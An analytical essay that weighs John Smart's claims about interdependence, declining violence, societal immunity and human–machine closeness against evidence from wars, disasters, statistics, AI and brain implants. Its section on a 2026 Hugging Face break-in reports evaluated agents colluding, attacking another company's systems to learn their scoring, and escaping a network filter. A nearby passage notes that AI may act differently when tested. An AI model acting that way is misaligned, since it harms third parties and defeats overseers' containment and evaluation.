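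On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. A new rule in the update tried to read a 21st piece of data when the software supplied only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

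Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 over five days. Hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. In China, where few organisations used CrowdStrike, airlines and banks mostly operated normally.

The crashed computers were less than 1% of all those running Windows, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals on which millions of people relied. Millions of computers failed together because they depended on the same supplier, not because the fault spread from one computer to another, as losses spread between banks in the banking model. The disruption then spread to passengers and patients.

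Relying on one supplier may still be sensible. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of a computer attack that costs it 10. Their combined loss averages 100 a year and is rarely more than 200. A shared security service cuts each firm's chance of an attack to 0.3%, but each year there is a 2% chance that the service itself fails and costs every firm 2. The average combined loss falls to 70, but in a year when the service fails it exceeds 2,000, about ten times the loss in a very bad year without the service.

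### Does needing people make us treat them better?

Smart believes that a largely hidden "network ethics and empathy" holds civilisations together, and that it grows with their complexity. He does not explain in any detail why it should. Robert Wright, an American journalist, gave a fuller argument in *Nonzero* (2000):

1. Many dealings between people are non-zero-sum, which means that both sides can gain or both can lose.
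2. New technology, especially for transport and communication, makes such dealings possible among more people and over greater distances.
3. Societies that take advantage of them become richer and stronger than their rivals, so their methods spread.
4. People who benefit from one another have a reason to care whether the others are doing well, and in time they come to see them as deserving moral concern.

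Wright thought war was one of the main reasons people learned to cooperate within their own group. His first three steps explain fairly well why trade and large states have grown over thousands of years.

The fourth step is much weaker. A slave owner depends on his slaves and has a reason to keep them alive, but that doesn't lead him to free them. The two towns have the same problem. While Hilltown can still make its own tools, it will refuse any bargain that leaves it with less than 75 sacks and 75 tools. Once Hilltown has lost that skill, Rivertown can demand nearly all its grain. The towns produce as much as before and need each other more, but the bargain can be far less fair.

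Self-interest does not always prevent war either. Norman Angell argued in 1909 that war between modern trading nations could not profit even the winner. Europe went to war five years later, when trade as a share of output was near a record high.

Later evidence is mixed. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, credits the growth of trade in the 1990s with reducing conflict between Israel and Jordan and between China and Taiwan. But peace also makes trade easier, so it may cause much of the trade. In a 2008 study of conflicts since 1950, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded heavily with each other, but more likely if they traded heavily with the rest of the world. A country with many trading partners has less to lose by fighting one of them. If they are right, worldwide trade could keep rising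 while any two neighbours have less and less reason to stay at peace.

### The dispute over declining violence

As evidence that people have become better, Smart cites *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), in which the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over centuries. England's annual homicide rate, for example, fell from between 4 and 100 per 100,000 people in the Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. Great powers have fought one another very rarely since 1945, a period historians call the Long Peace. Pinker's explanations include stronger states, commerce and wider sympathy for strangers, so even if he is right about the decline, interdependence is only one possible cause.

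In reply to a reader, Smart also agreed with the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman that people were much less violent before the age of empires than Pinker had thought. If so, violence increased when societies first became large and complex, which is hard to reconcile with Smart's idea that goodness grows with complexity.

The main statistical dispute is about war. A few enormous wars cause most war deaths, so a long quiet period may be luck. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people each. Wars that killed at least five million came 93 years apart on average. If they occurred at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one would be 52%.

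They also argue that past averages understate the danger, because the worst possible war has not happened yet. After adjusting for population growth, they estimate that the true average death toll of large conflicts is about twice the recorded average. In their view, the data don't support the claim that war has become either less or more common.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset used simulated histories to test whether the Long Peace could have arisen by chance. He kept the starting dates of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the real ones, so the risk of a large war never changed. Even so, 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He calculated that the peace would have to last about another century before it was statistically significant.

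Clauset also explains why dividing deaths by world population nearly always produces a decline. If wars stay the same size while population quadruples, deaths per person fall by 75%. The per-person rate is useful for estimating a person's risk of dying in a war, but it cannot show that governments have become less willing to fight.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he found no long-term decline in war by any measure he tried, and no change in the chance that a small war would become a very large one. The center's *An End to War?* adds that he counted about two wars per century that engulfed the whole international system, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of seventy years without one is 24%.

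In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker argued that the Long Peace is a fact about the past and not a forecast. He thought luck was an unlikely explanation because states had changed in other ways as the number of wars fell. They had almost stopped conquering territory, and they had cut conscription and the share of their income they spent on their armed forces. He added that war could have become less likely even though the worst imaginable war would now be more destructive.

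Other statisticians do find changes. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, detected shifts in the pattern of deaths around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and in 1994. But van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no decline in the actual sizes of wars between 1816 and 2007. Clauset himself says that his test can't rule out a modest change. By his definition there were only five large wars between 1940 and 2003, which is too few to tell much from.

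None of these objections applies to the fall in homicide, which does not depend on a few huge events. The economist Michael Spagat observes that much of Pinker's book would still hold even if the part about war were wrong.

### Conflict in the 2020s

Reiter reported in 2020 that, by his data, there had been no war between states for seventeen years, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that run in 2022. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, twice as many as the year before, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II*.

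Organised violence killed about 245,000 people in 2025, up from about 188,000 in 2024. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, attributes about 153,000 of the 2025 deaths to fighting in conflicts that involved a state. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, according to Bianet's *Devletler arası çatışmalar 1946’dan bu yana en yüksek seviyede*. Most of the rest of the 245,000 were civilians whom armed groups or governments killed deliberately, many of them in Sudan.

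The 153,000 battle deaths come to about 1.9 per 100,000 people worldwide, compared with roughly 20 at the height of the Korean War. So the 2020s have reversed the decline that followed the Cold War, but not the larger decline before it. Some of the evidence in Pinker's reply has also weakened, because Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine, several European countries have brought back conscription, and military spending is rising.

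These deaths count against the idea that interdependence reliably prevents war, since the European Union was Russia's largest trading partner when Russia invaded. They do not show that interdependence causes war.

### Interdependence as a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that governments can use interdependence to coerce one another. In their account, new users of a global network gain most by joining where everyone else already is, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut its opponents out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

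Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used its records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. Iran could not respond in kind, because it controlled no comparable hub.

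China used a chokepoint of its own in 2025. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the strongest magnets. In April, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. In May, Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. The United States had imported only about $170 million of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, so the cost of losing them was far greater than their share of trade would suggest.

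Farrell and Newman's argument undermines the claim that interdependence makes societies more ethical, because the same dependence that benefits both sides also lets one threaten the other. It also suggests why interdependence may stop growing. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, then cut deliveries during the war in Ukraine. European governments paid heavily to find other suppliers, and by 2024 Russia's share had fallen to about 19%. Much of the replacement came from the United States, which supplied nearly half of the Union's liquefied gas that year, so Europe had partly replaced its dependence on Russia with dependence on the United States.

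## Do societies become harder to destroy?

Smart's third claim is that sociotechnical systems gain immunity, meaning they resist a harm better after going through it. Europe lost most of its Russian gas and found other suppliers within a few years. Smart expects such recoveries to leave a society stronger.

Immunity is easy to confuse with robustness, resilience and antifragility. A town beside a river is robust if its walls keep a flood out. It is resilient if it floods but recovers quickly. It is immune if, after one flood, residents see the next one coming sooner and lose less to it. It is antifragile, in the writer Nassim Taleb's term, if the flood leaves it better off than it would have been without one. In his 2026 essay, Smart recommends antifragility, but only under stress that is "not excessive or chronic"; a town that gains from a small flood may not survive one ten times larger.

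Immunity to one harm does not guarantee immunity to others. People who recover from measles almost never catch it again, but in 2019 Michael Mina and colleagues found that the infection had destroyed between 11% and 73% of children's antibodies against other diseases.

The argument that societies become harder to destroy can be set out like this:

1. Life, and later technology, has come through every past catastrophe without a lasting halt.
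2. Survivors learn defences from each catastrophe and keep them.
3. New dangers do not grow faster than the defences.
4. Therefore, the risk of ruin falls over time.

Smart argues for the first two premises and says much less about the third, without which the conclusion does not follow.

### Has progress ever halted?

In a comment under his 2021 essay, Smart wrote that Earth's great extinctions killed most species but destroyed very little genetic diversity. He called catastrophes "catalytic" because a burst of new forms followed each one. These bursts did occur, but slowly. After the worst extinction, about 252 million years ago, ecosystems took several million years to recover.

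Alex's main example was the Roman Empire. Smart replied that its fall was "not much of a fall for the network", because monks spread practical skills, water wheels multiplied across Europe and science moved to the Middle East. Alex answered that travel and trade became harder and life in England got worse for many people, which looked to him like a network breaking up.

In *The Measure of Civilization*, the historian Ian Morris (2013) scores societies over thousands of years on their energy use, the size of their largest city, their information technology and their capacity for war. On his scores, China around 1100 roughly equalled Rome at its height a thousand years earlier, and no society went far beyond that level until the eighteenth century. So even if the lead moved east, the most advanced society was below the Roman level for most of that millennium. This supports Alex, although the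 early scores are rough.

Smart could reply that the network recovered from the setback. But any particular society can be destroyed even if the network is, as he puts it, "almost always progressing somewhere". In 2023 Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied the lifespans of 324 premodern states and found that the risk of collapse rose over a state's first two centuries, then levelled off. If states had been gaining immunity as they aged, the risk should have fallen.

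### Survivors and the anthropic shadow

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that survived. Alex gave the example of wartime analysts deciding where aircraft needed more armour. The armour belonged where returning aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Alex objected to Smart's embryo example as another case of survivorship bias.

Smart answered that he was describing a survival curve, which gives the odds of staying alive from each age onwards. These odds improve until an organism matures. Such a curve need not be biased, but drawing one requires counting the deaths as well as the survivors. Nobody has counted the planets on which intelligent life died out, so there is no such curve for civilisations like ours.

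People can't find evidence in their own past of a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, so they may underestimate how common such catastrophes are. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record the "anthropic shadow". *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, an earlier paper by Ćirković (2007), uses the impact that killed the dinosaurs as an example. A much smaller impact might have left the dinosaurs dominant, and a much larger one might have killed our ancestors too. People could therefore only find an impact of roughly that size at that point in their past, whatever the usual size of impacts.

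The paper's toy model has two quantities. P is the probability of a catastrophe, and Q is the probability that observers still appear if it happens. Among observers, the share who find a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of catastrophe (P), and observers have a 10% chance of appearing after one (Q). Catastrophe strikes 500 planets, and observers appear on 50 of those and on all 500 that escaped. Only 9% of the 550 planets with observers have a catastrophe in their records, so observers who took that figure as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

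The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejected this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that although there are some histories we could not have observed, this does not bias the estimates of someone who reasons correctly from all the evidence, because survival is itself evidence. Suppose a lethal catastrophe has either a 50% or a 10% chance of happening in each of ten periods. No survivor could have such a catastrophe in their past, but the chance of surviving all ten periods is 0.1% if the risk is 50% and 35% if it is 10%. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by more than 300 to 1. The philosopher John Leslie made the point with the example of a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and lives. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

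The reply is less convincing if very many planets face the same risk. Some would then have survivors even at the higher risk, so we should expect somebody to be alive to ask the question. Philosophers disagree about how to reason as one observer among many, and whether our own survival still counts as evidence depends on the answer.

Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which estimates how often events such as a collapse of the vacuum of space might destroy a planet. They reasoned that if such events were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could reach them. Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that such events happen less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that, for planetary catastrophes,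 Earth's formation date is no evidence of the rate. If every planet faces the same yearly risk from the day it forms, late planets are as likely as early ones to last long enough for observers to appear.

The dispute may not matter much for natural dangers. Our species is about 200,000 years old. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that if the yearly risk of natural extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. They also tested several models of how our having survived could bias the estimate, and found that this upper limit on the risk was unlikely to be badly wrong.

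No such record exists for dangers that people have created. Nuclear weapons are 81 years old. If they had carried a 1% chance of destroying civilisation every year, civilisation would still have had a 44% chance of lasting this long, so our survival is only weak evidence against a risk that high.

### How fast the risk has to fall

Even if the risk is falling, societies may not last. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) puts the yearly risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%. It relies on the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random member of all the people who will ever live. If trillions of people were still to come, it would be surprising to find ourselves so near the beginning. The argument is very controversial, but Ord reached a similar figure without it in *The Precipice* (2020). He judged each danger separately and estimated a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the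 next hundred years, or about 0.18% a year.

The table is based on a starting risk of 0.2% a year and no recovery after a catastrophe. Where the risk falls, it falls in steps.

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2% | 13.5% | 2 in a billion | 0 |
| Halves every century | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Halves every 300 years | 34% | 30% | 30% |
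| Halves every century, but never falls below 0.01% | 65% | 26% | 0 |
| Falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on | 56% | 35% | 0 |

A society has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if its future yearly risks of destruction add up to a finite total. When the risk halves every century, the totals for successive centuries are 20%, 10%, 5% and so on. These add up to 40%, which gives a survival chance of e^(−0.4), or 67%. In the last row, the risk keeps falling, but so slowly that the total grows without limit.

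If the risk halves every century, a floor of 0.01% makes almost no difference over the first thousand years, but over 10,000 years it cuts the chance of survival from 67% to 26%. Smart's argument therefore holds only if the risk falls fast enough and never stops falling. Ord's estimates suggest the risk has recently been rising. He puts the risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so nearly all of his one-in-six estimate comes from human activity.

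### Defences that people learned

The best support for the premise about learning is the fall in deaths from natural disasters. According to Our World in Data, which uses a long-running disaster database, disasters killed roughly half a million people a year in the 1920s and about 45,000 a year in the 2010s. World population nearly quadrupled over that period, so the death rate fell about 40-fold. A few droughts and floods account for most of the early deaths, so the size of the fall depends on which decades are compared.

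Bangladesh shows how a society can become harder to destroy. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there, and another in 1991 killed about 140,000. The government and the Red Crescent built shelters and organised tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings. Cyclone Sidr, which was of similar strength, killed about 3,400 in 2007. This is immunity in the strict sense, because people had learned from one harm how to resist the same harm later.

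The evidence from COVID-19 is more mixed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine less than eleven months later. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps, took about four years. Researchers moved this quickly partly because they had already learned how to stabilise the key protein of a related coronavirus, MERS, which appeared in 2012.

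The World Health Organization nevertheless estimates that there were 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. About two-thirds came in 2021, when vaccines existed but most people had not yet had one. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. A later study by John Ioannidis and colleagues put the figure at 2.5 million over more than four years. On either estimate, scientists had developed a way to protect people long before most people received it.

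### Defences that people lost

Societies also have to keep their defences. *Understanding cyclic vulnerability to reduce the risk of global collapse* (Butler, 2016) compares societies' vulnerability to a disease that returns in waves. After an epidemic, most survivors are immune. Their immunity fades, children grow up without any, and eventually enough people are vulnerable for another epidemic. Butler thinks collective memory fades in a similar way, and gives global conflict, inequality and economic history as examples.

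Measles fits his description closely. The vaccine worked so well in the United States that few parents have seen the disease, and some now refuse to vaccinate their children. In 2025 the country had more than 2,000 cases, the most in over thirty years. That August, the US government cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, a type that was among the first to reach the public in the pandemic.

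Bacteria also adapt to the defences used against them. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the bacteria that can survive it multiply, so each use makes the drug slightly less effective. Researchers in the GRAM project, an international study of drug resistance, estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. They expect about 1.9 million a year by 2050 if nothing changes. Yet deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, mainly because vaccines and clean water prevented many infections.

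Whether a threat adapts to defences matters to the third premise. Cyclones do not change when people build shelters, so every improvement in defence against them is a lasting gain. Bacteria, hostile states and criminals do adapt, so people may have to keep improving their defences just to stay as safe as they were.

### The black ball

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, set out in a 2019 paper, is the most direct challenge to that premise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but they cannot undo an invention.

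His main example is "easy nukes", atomic bombs that anyone could make at home. Real atomic bombs take rare materials and a large industrial effort, but nobody knew in advance that they would. If they had been easy to make, a few violent people in each million would have been enough to destroy most cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its collective problems, and at least some people want to cause destruction. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

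A small risk accumulates with repeated draws from the urn. If each major invention had a 1% chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one would be 63% after 100 inventions and 95% after 300. These figures assume that the draws are independent, but one invention can make another less dangerous, as rapid vaccines would do for an engineered virus, so the order in which inventions arrive matters.

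Bostrom's suggested remedies include effective global government and, in an extreme case, surveillance of everyone at all times. Critics reply that these measures could create a tyranny nobody could remove, which might be as bad as the danger they were meant to prevent. Bostrom accepts that the remedies carry serious risks and does not recommend them without qualification.

Smart is closer to Bostrom on this point than his optimism suggests. In the passage Carrico quoted in his IEET essay, Smart said that people can "massively delay and dampen" harmful technologies and speed up protective ones, including research on immune systems. If so, immunity depends on people making the right choices in time. Evo Devo Universe, the community Smart co-founded, also accepts that humanity's growing adaptiveness can "fail, or create new risks and threats".

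### Attackers and defenders

Whether new technology makes societies safer depends partly on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that which side benefits more can change as both improve. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders have the same chance of finding any one of them. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss.

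If attackers and defenders each find 10% of 100 flaws, attackers have on average 9 that defenders missed. If each side finds half, attackers have 25. The number falls to 9 when each side finds 90%, and to about 1 at 99%. Better tools for everybody therefore help attackers first and defenders later. But even one remaining flaw may be enough to break in, and a repair does not help defenders if users do not install it.

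Biology may be less favourable to defenders. A person can copy a virus's genetic sequence in a second, but manufacturers need months to make a vaccine and health workers need longer to give it to billions of people.

### Will AI develop an immune system?

Smart (2026) says "AI immune systems are emerging". He means security software that works locally and in many copies, like white blood cells. He adds that people increasingly rely on AIs to audit other AIs for bias, deception and unsafe behaviour.

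There is some evidence that societies become harder to destroy. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched large open-source programs for security flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and they repaired 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Auditing works best when the auditor makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Smart advises people to consult at least two competing AIs before any important decision. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If half of each AI's errors come from a shared source, such as the same faulty training data, both will be wrong at least 5% of the time.

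He also thinks developers are domesticating AI by retiring systems that do not serve people well. In *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), he presented this more cautiously, as an assumption that people could select self-improving computers for stability, the way they had selected domestic animals over some 5,000 breeding cycles. Breeders could watch how a dog behaved in daily life, but an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Selection would then favour systems that do well in tests, which might not be the safest ones.

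#### Many small systems against a few large ones

Smart's larger hope is a balance of power between central and personal AIs. He expects millions of personal AIs to resist if a company's or government's central AI tries to take too much power, and central AIs to help detect and stop any personal AI that turns malicious. He admits that personal AIs have very little security today. He also expects them to run soon in private clouds supplied by the major AI providers, which would give those companies some control over the systems meant to check them.

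He cites the Epoch AI figures mentioned earlier as evidence that the balance is shifting. According to those figures, decentralised AI is growing twentyfold a year and central systems fivefold, and local AI will be ahead by 2031.

The figures appear to come from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The twentyfold growth is in the largest training runs that pool computers over the internet, not in the total computing done by personal or local AI. The fivefold growth is in the computing power used to train leading models, which Epoch AI estimates has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2020.

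The largest pooled runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest central ones. Epoch calculated that pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, which gives Smart's date of 2031. But Epoch considered this unlikely this decade. By comparing pooled training with Bitcoin and with the largest volunteer computing project, it estimated that runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times today's size. Growing twentyfold a year for five and a half years would make them about 14 million times larger.

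Even with equal computing power, pooled training would produce a less capable model, because it loses efficiency as more computers join. A simple extrapolation in the same article suggests that a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power for the same result. The article does not project that local AI will be more capable.

Smart's figure for falling costs is closer to its apparent source. In 2025 Epoch found that the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold. Smart's range of 40- to 100-fold includes that median but understates how much the rate varies.

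Another of Epoch's findings supports him better. In August 2025 it reported that a model small enough to run on one powerful gaming computer could match the best systems from six to twelve months earlier. Personal AIs may therefore stay fairly close behind central ones, but the lag could still be too long if a new system can do serious damage in its first year.

Smart also relies on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent movements almost always succeeded once 3.5% of the population took part. He suggests that people could reach this threshold by having their AIs boycott a company or flood a regulator with legal arguments. But Chenoweth counted people who turned up in person, often at some risk. A regulator would learn much less about how many people care from a million automated letters, and may use another AI to filter them.

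#### The break-in at Hugging Face

These ideas had an unplanned test in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a large group of its AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

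After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the evaluation scored them.

Detection partly succeeded. The victim disclosed the attack within days, which fits Smart's view that defence should be local. The company running the agents was best placed to notice, but it took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its agents. Having many agents did not provide protection either. Smart expects many separate AIs to restrain one another, but these came from one developer, and more than half cooperated in the attack.

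OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training of new models for two weeks, and outside investigators published what they had learned. These are the first steps towards immunity. But on 20 September, two months after the first breach, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The second breach appears to have been much smaller, but an agent had again escaped an environment that OpenAI built to contain it.

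## Are people and machines growing closer?

Smart expects personal AIs to defend their owners against larger systems, and they could do this well only if they knew those owners intimately. This is part of the fourth claim, that machines come closer to the people who use them. "Closer" can mean at least five things:

- nearness to the body, or depth inside it
- bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between person and machine each second
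- hours of use
- the machine's knowledge of the person, which we can test by how well it predicts what they will say or choose
- emotional attachment, or how much the person would miss the machine

The table compares four devices. The last column describes one man, Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed him for nearly two years. The speeds for phone typing and conversation come from the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The row on attachment is a rough judgement.

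| | Pacemaker | Smartphone | Chatbot with memory | Brain implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | in the chest, with wires in the heart | in a hand or pocket | in a distant data centre | in the brain |
| Speed from person to machine | nothing sent deliberately | 36 words a minute, typed | up to 160 words a minute, spoken | 56 words a minute |
| Daily use | 24 hours | several hours | usually minutes | 9.5 hours |
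| Knowledge | heart rhythm | movements, contacts, photos | whatever the user confides | attempted speech and movement |
| Attachment | slight | moderate | sometimes strong | little studied |

Machines can come closer to people in one way without coming closer in others. Surgeons have implanted pacemakers since 1958, but the devices still record little about their owners beyond their heartbeats. By contrast, a user may tell a chatbot that runs hundreds of kilometres away why she is thinking of leaving her husband.

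### What forecasters expected

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He compared it to the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which cannot reproduce without each other. When he recorded his working hours, he found that he spent about 85% of his thinking time preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do that work while people set the goals and judged the results. He thought the partnership might be only a stage before machines could think alone. One estimate was that they would do so by about 1980, which would leave some 15 years of symbiosis, though Licklider added that it might be 10 or 500.

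In the 2003 timetable that Chou recorded, Smart predicted that people would talk to computers in ordinary language between 2020 and 2040. In the same period, software would use conversations and wearable cameras to build a model of its user, in a first generation of "personality capture". Between 2040 and 2050, the model would extend to the user's motives, history and emotional state, and bring a deeper symbiosis. Smart expected hardly anyone to enhance their body before 2040, because of concerns about fairness and ethics.

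In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and link it to computers elsewhere. In 1999, he predicted that by 2019 people would start to treat automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers.

The dates for some of these forecasts have passed. For decades, people have worked with computers much as Licklider hoped, and that stage has lasted far longer than the 15 years he thought it might. Kurzweil was right about companions, since the app Replika opened to the public in 2017, though few people used such programs by 2019. The spoken-language interfaces Smart predicted arrived early in his twenty-year window, and he has been right so far about bodily enhancement. Cameras that record a person's whole day are still unusual.

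Personality capture has begun, at least in the laboratory. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and asked it to answer a social survey as each person would. The model matched their answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

Kurzweil's brain robots are not due yet, but nobody has tested anything like them in a person. Today's implants are electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain.

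### Implants that read speech and movement

Harrell joined the BrainGate2 trial in 2023, and surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, every 80 milliseconds software estimates which sound he is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. At first a researcher had to be present. After nine months his carers could set up the system themselves in about 20 minutes, and he went from using it a few times a week to using it almost every day.

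He has since used it for more than 3,800 hours at home and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. When he typed by moving his head, he managed about 6.3 words a minute, according to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*. He also works full time.

The system's best-known result, more than 99% of words correct, comes from tests in which Harrell read sentences aloud at about 31 words a minute. He usually prefers to mouth the words silently, which is faster and less tiring. In tests of silent speech he reached 50 words a minute with 96.5% of words correct. In daily use, he rated 53% of his sentences completely correct, corrected another 13% himself and rated 26% mostly correct. The remaining 8% were wrong. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were independent, that 53% would mean about 94% of words were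 correct.

Speech implants have improved mainly in accuracy. Two trials in 2023 reached 62 and 78 words a minute, both faster than Harrell, but the slower of the two got almost a quarter of the words wrong.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, implanted its first device in January 2024. It had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and more than 30 by November 2026. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that US regulators have let the company start a pivotal trial, which could support an application to sell the device. The implant itself doesn't have approval.

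The first participant has recorded more than 9,000 hours, according to Neuralink figures reported in The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. That is about nine hours a day, close to Harrell's average. Neuralink also says that several participants can control a cursor as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

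Other groups are smaller. BrainGate2 plans to enrol 27 people, according to Vidal's *Une interface cerveaumachine utilisable à domicile de manière autonome*. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the first participant in a trial of a Paradromics implant, a 68-year-old woman in Michigan. The implant has more than 400 electrodes, and a unit in her chest sends its signals out wirelessly.

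Well over 100,000 people already have electrodes in their brains to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but those devices mostly send signals into the brain. Implants that read what a person is trying to say or do are still in trials with a few dozen people, all of whom have severe disabilities. The growing number of people with these implants shows that the devices are useful to patients, but it is little evidence about whether healthy people would want one.

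A healthy person would be more likely to accept a device that needs no surgery, but such devices perform much worse than implants. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers used magnetic brain scans to work out what volunteers were typing on a keyboard, and got 29% of characters wrong.

### Ten bits per second

Musk wants Neuralink to do more than help patients. In *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first participant, Vance reports that Musk expects humans and machines to become one. Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow, and that a faster link would let them live in symbiosis with AI.

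This assumes that people think much faster than they can type or speak. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that they don't. It measures behaviour in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A fast typist presses ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in around a billion bits per second.

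People take in information at a similar rate when they don't have to move. Champions who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it first, and one record holder did so for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at roughly 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

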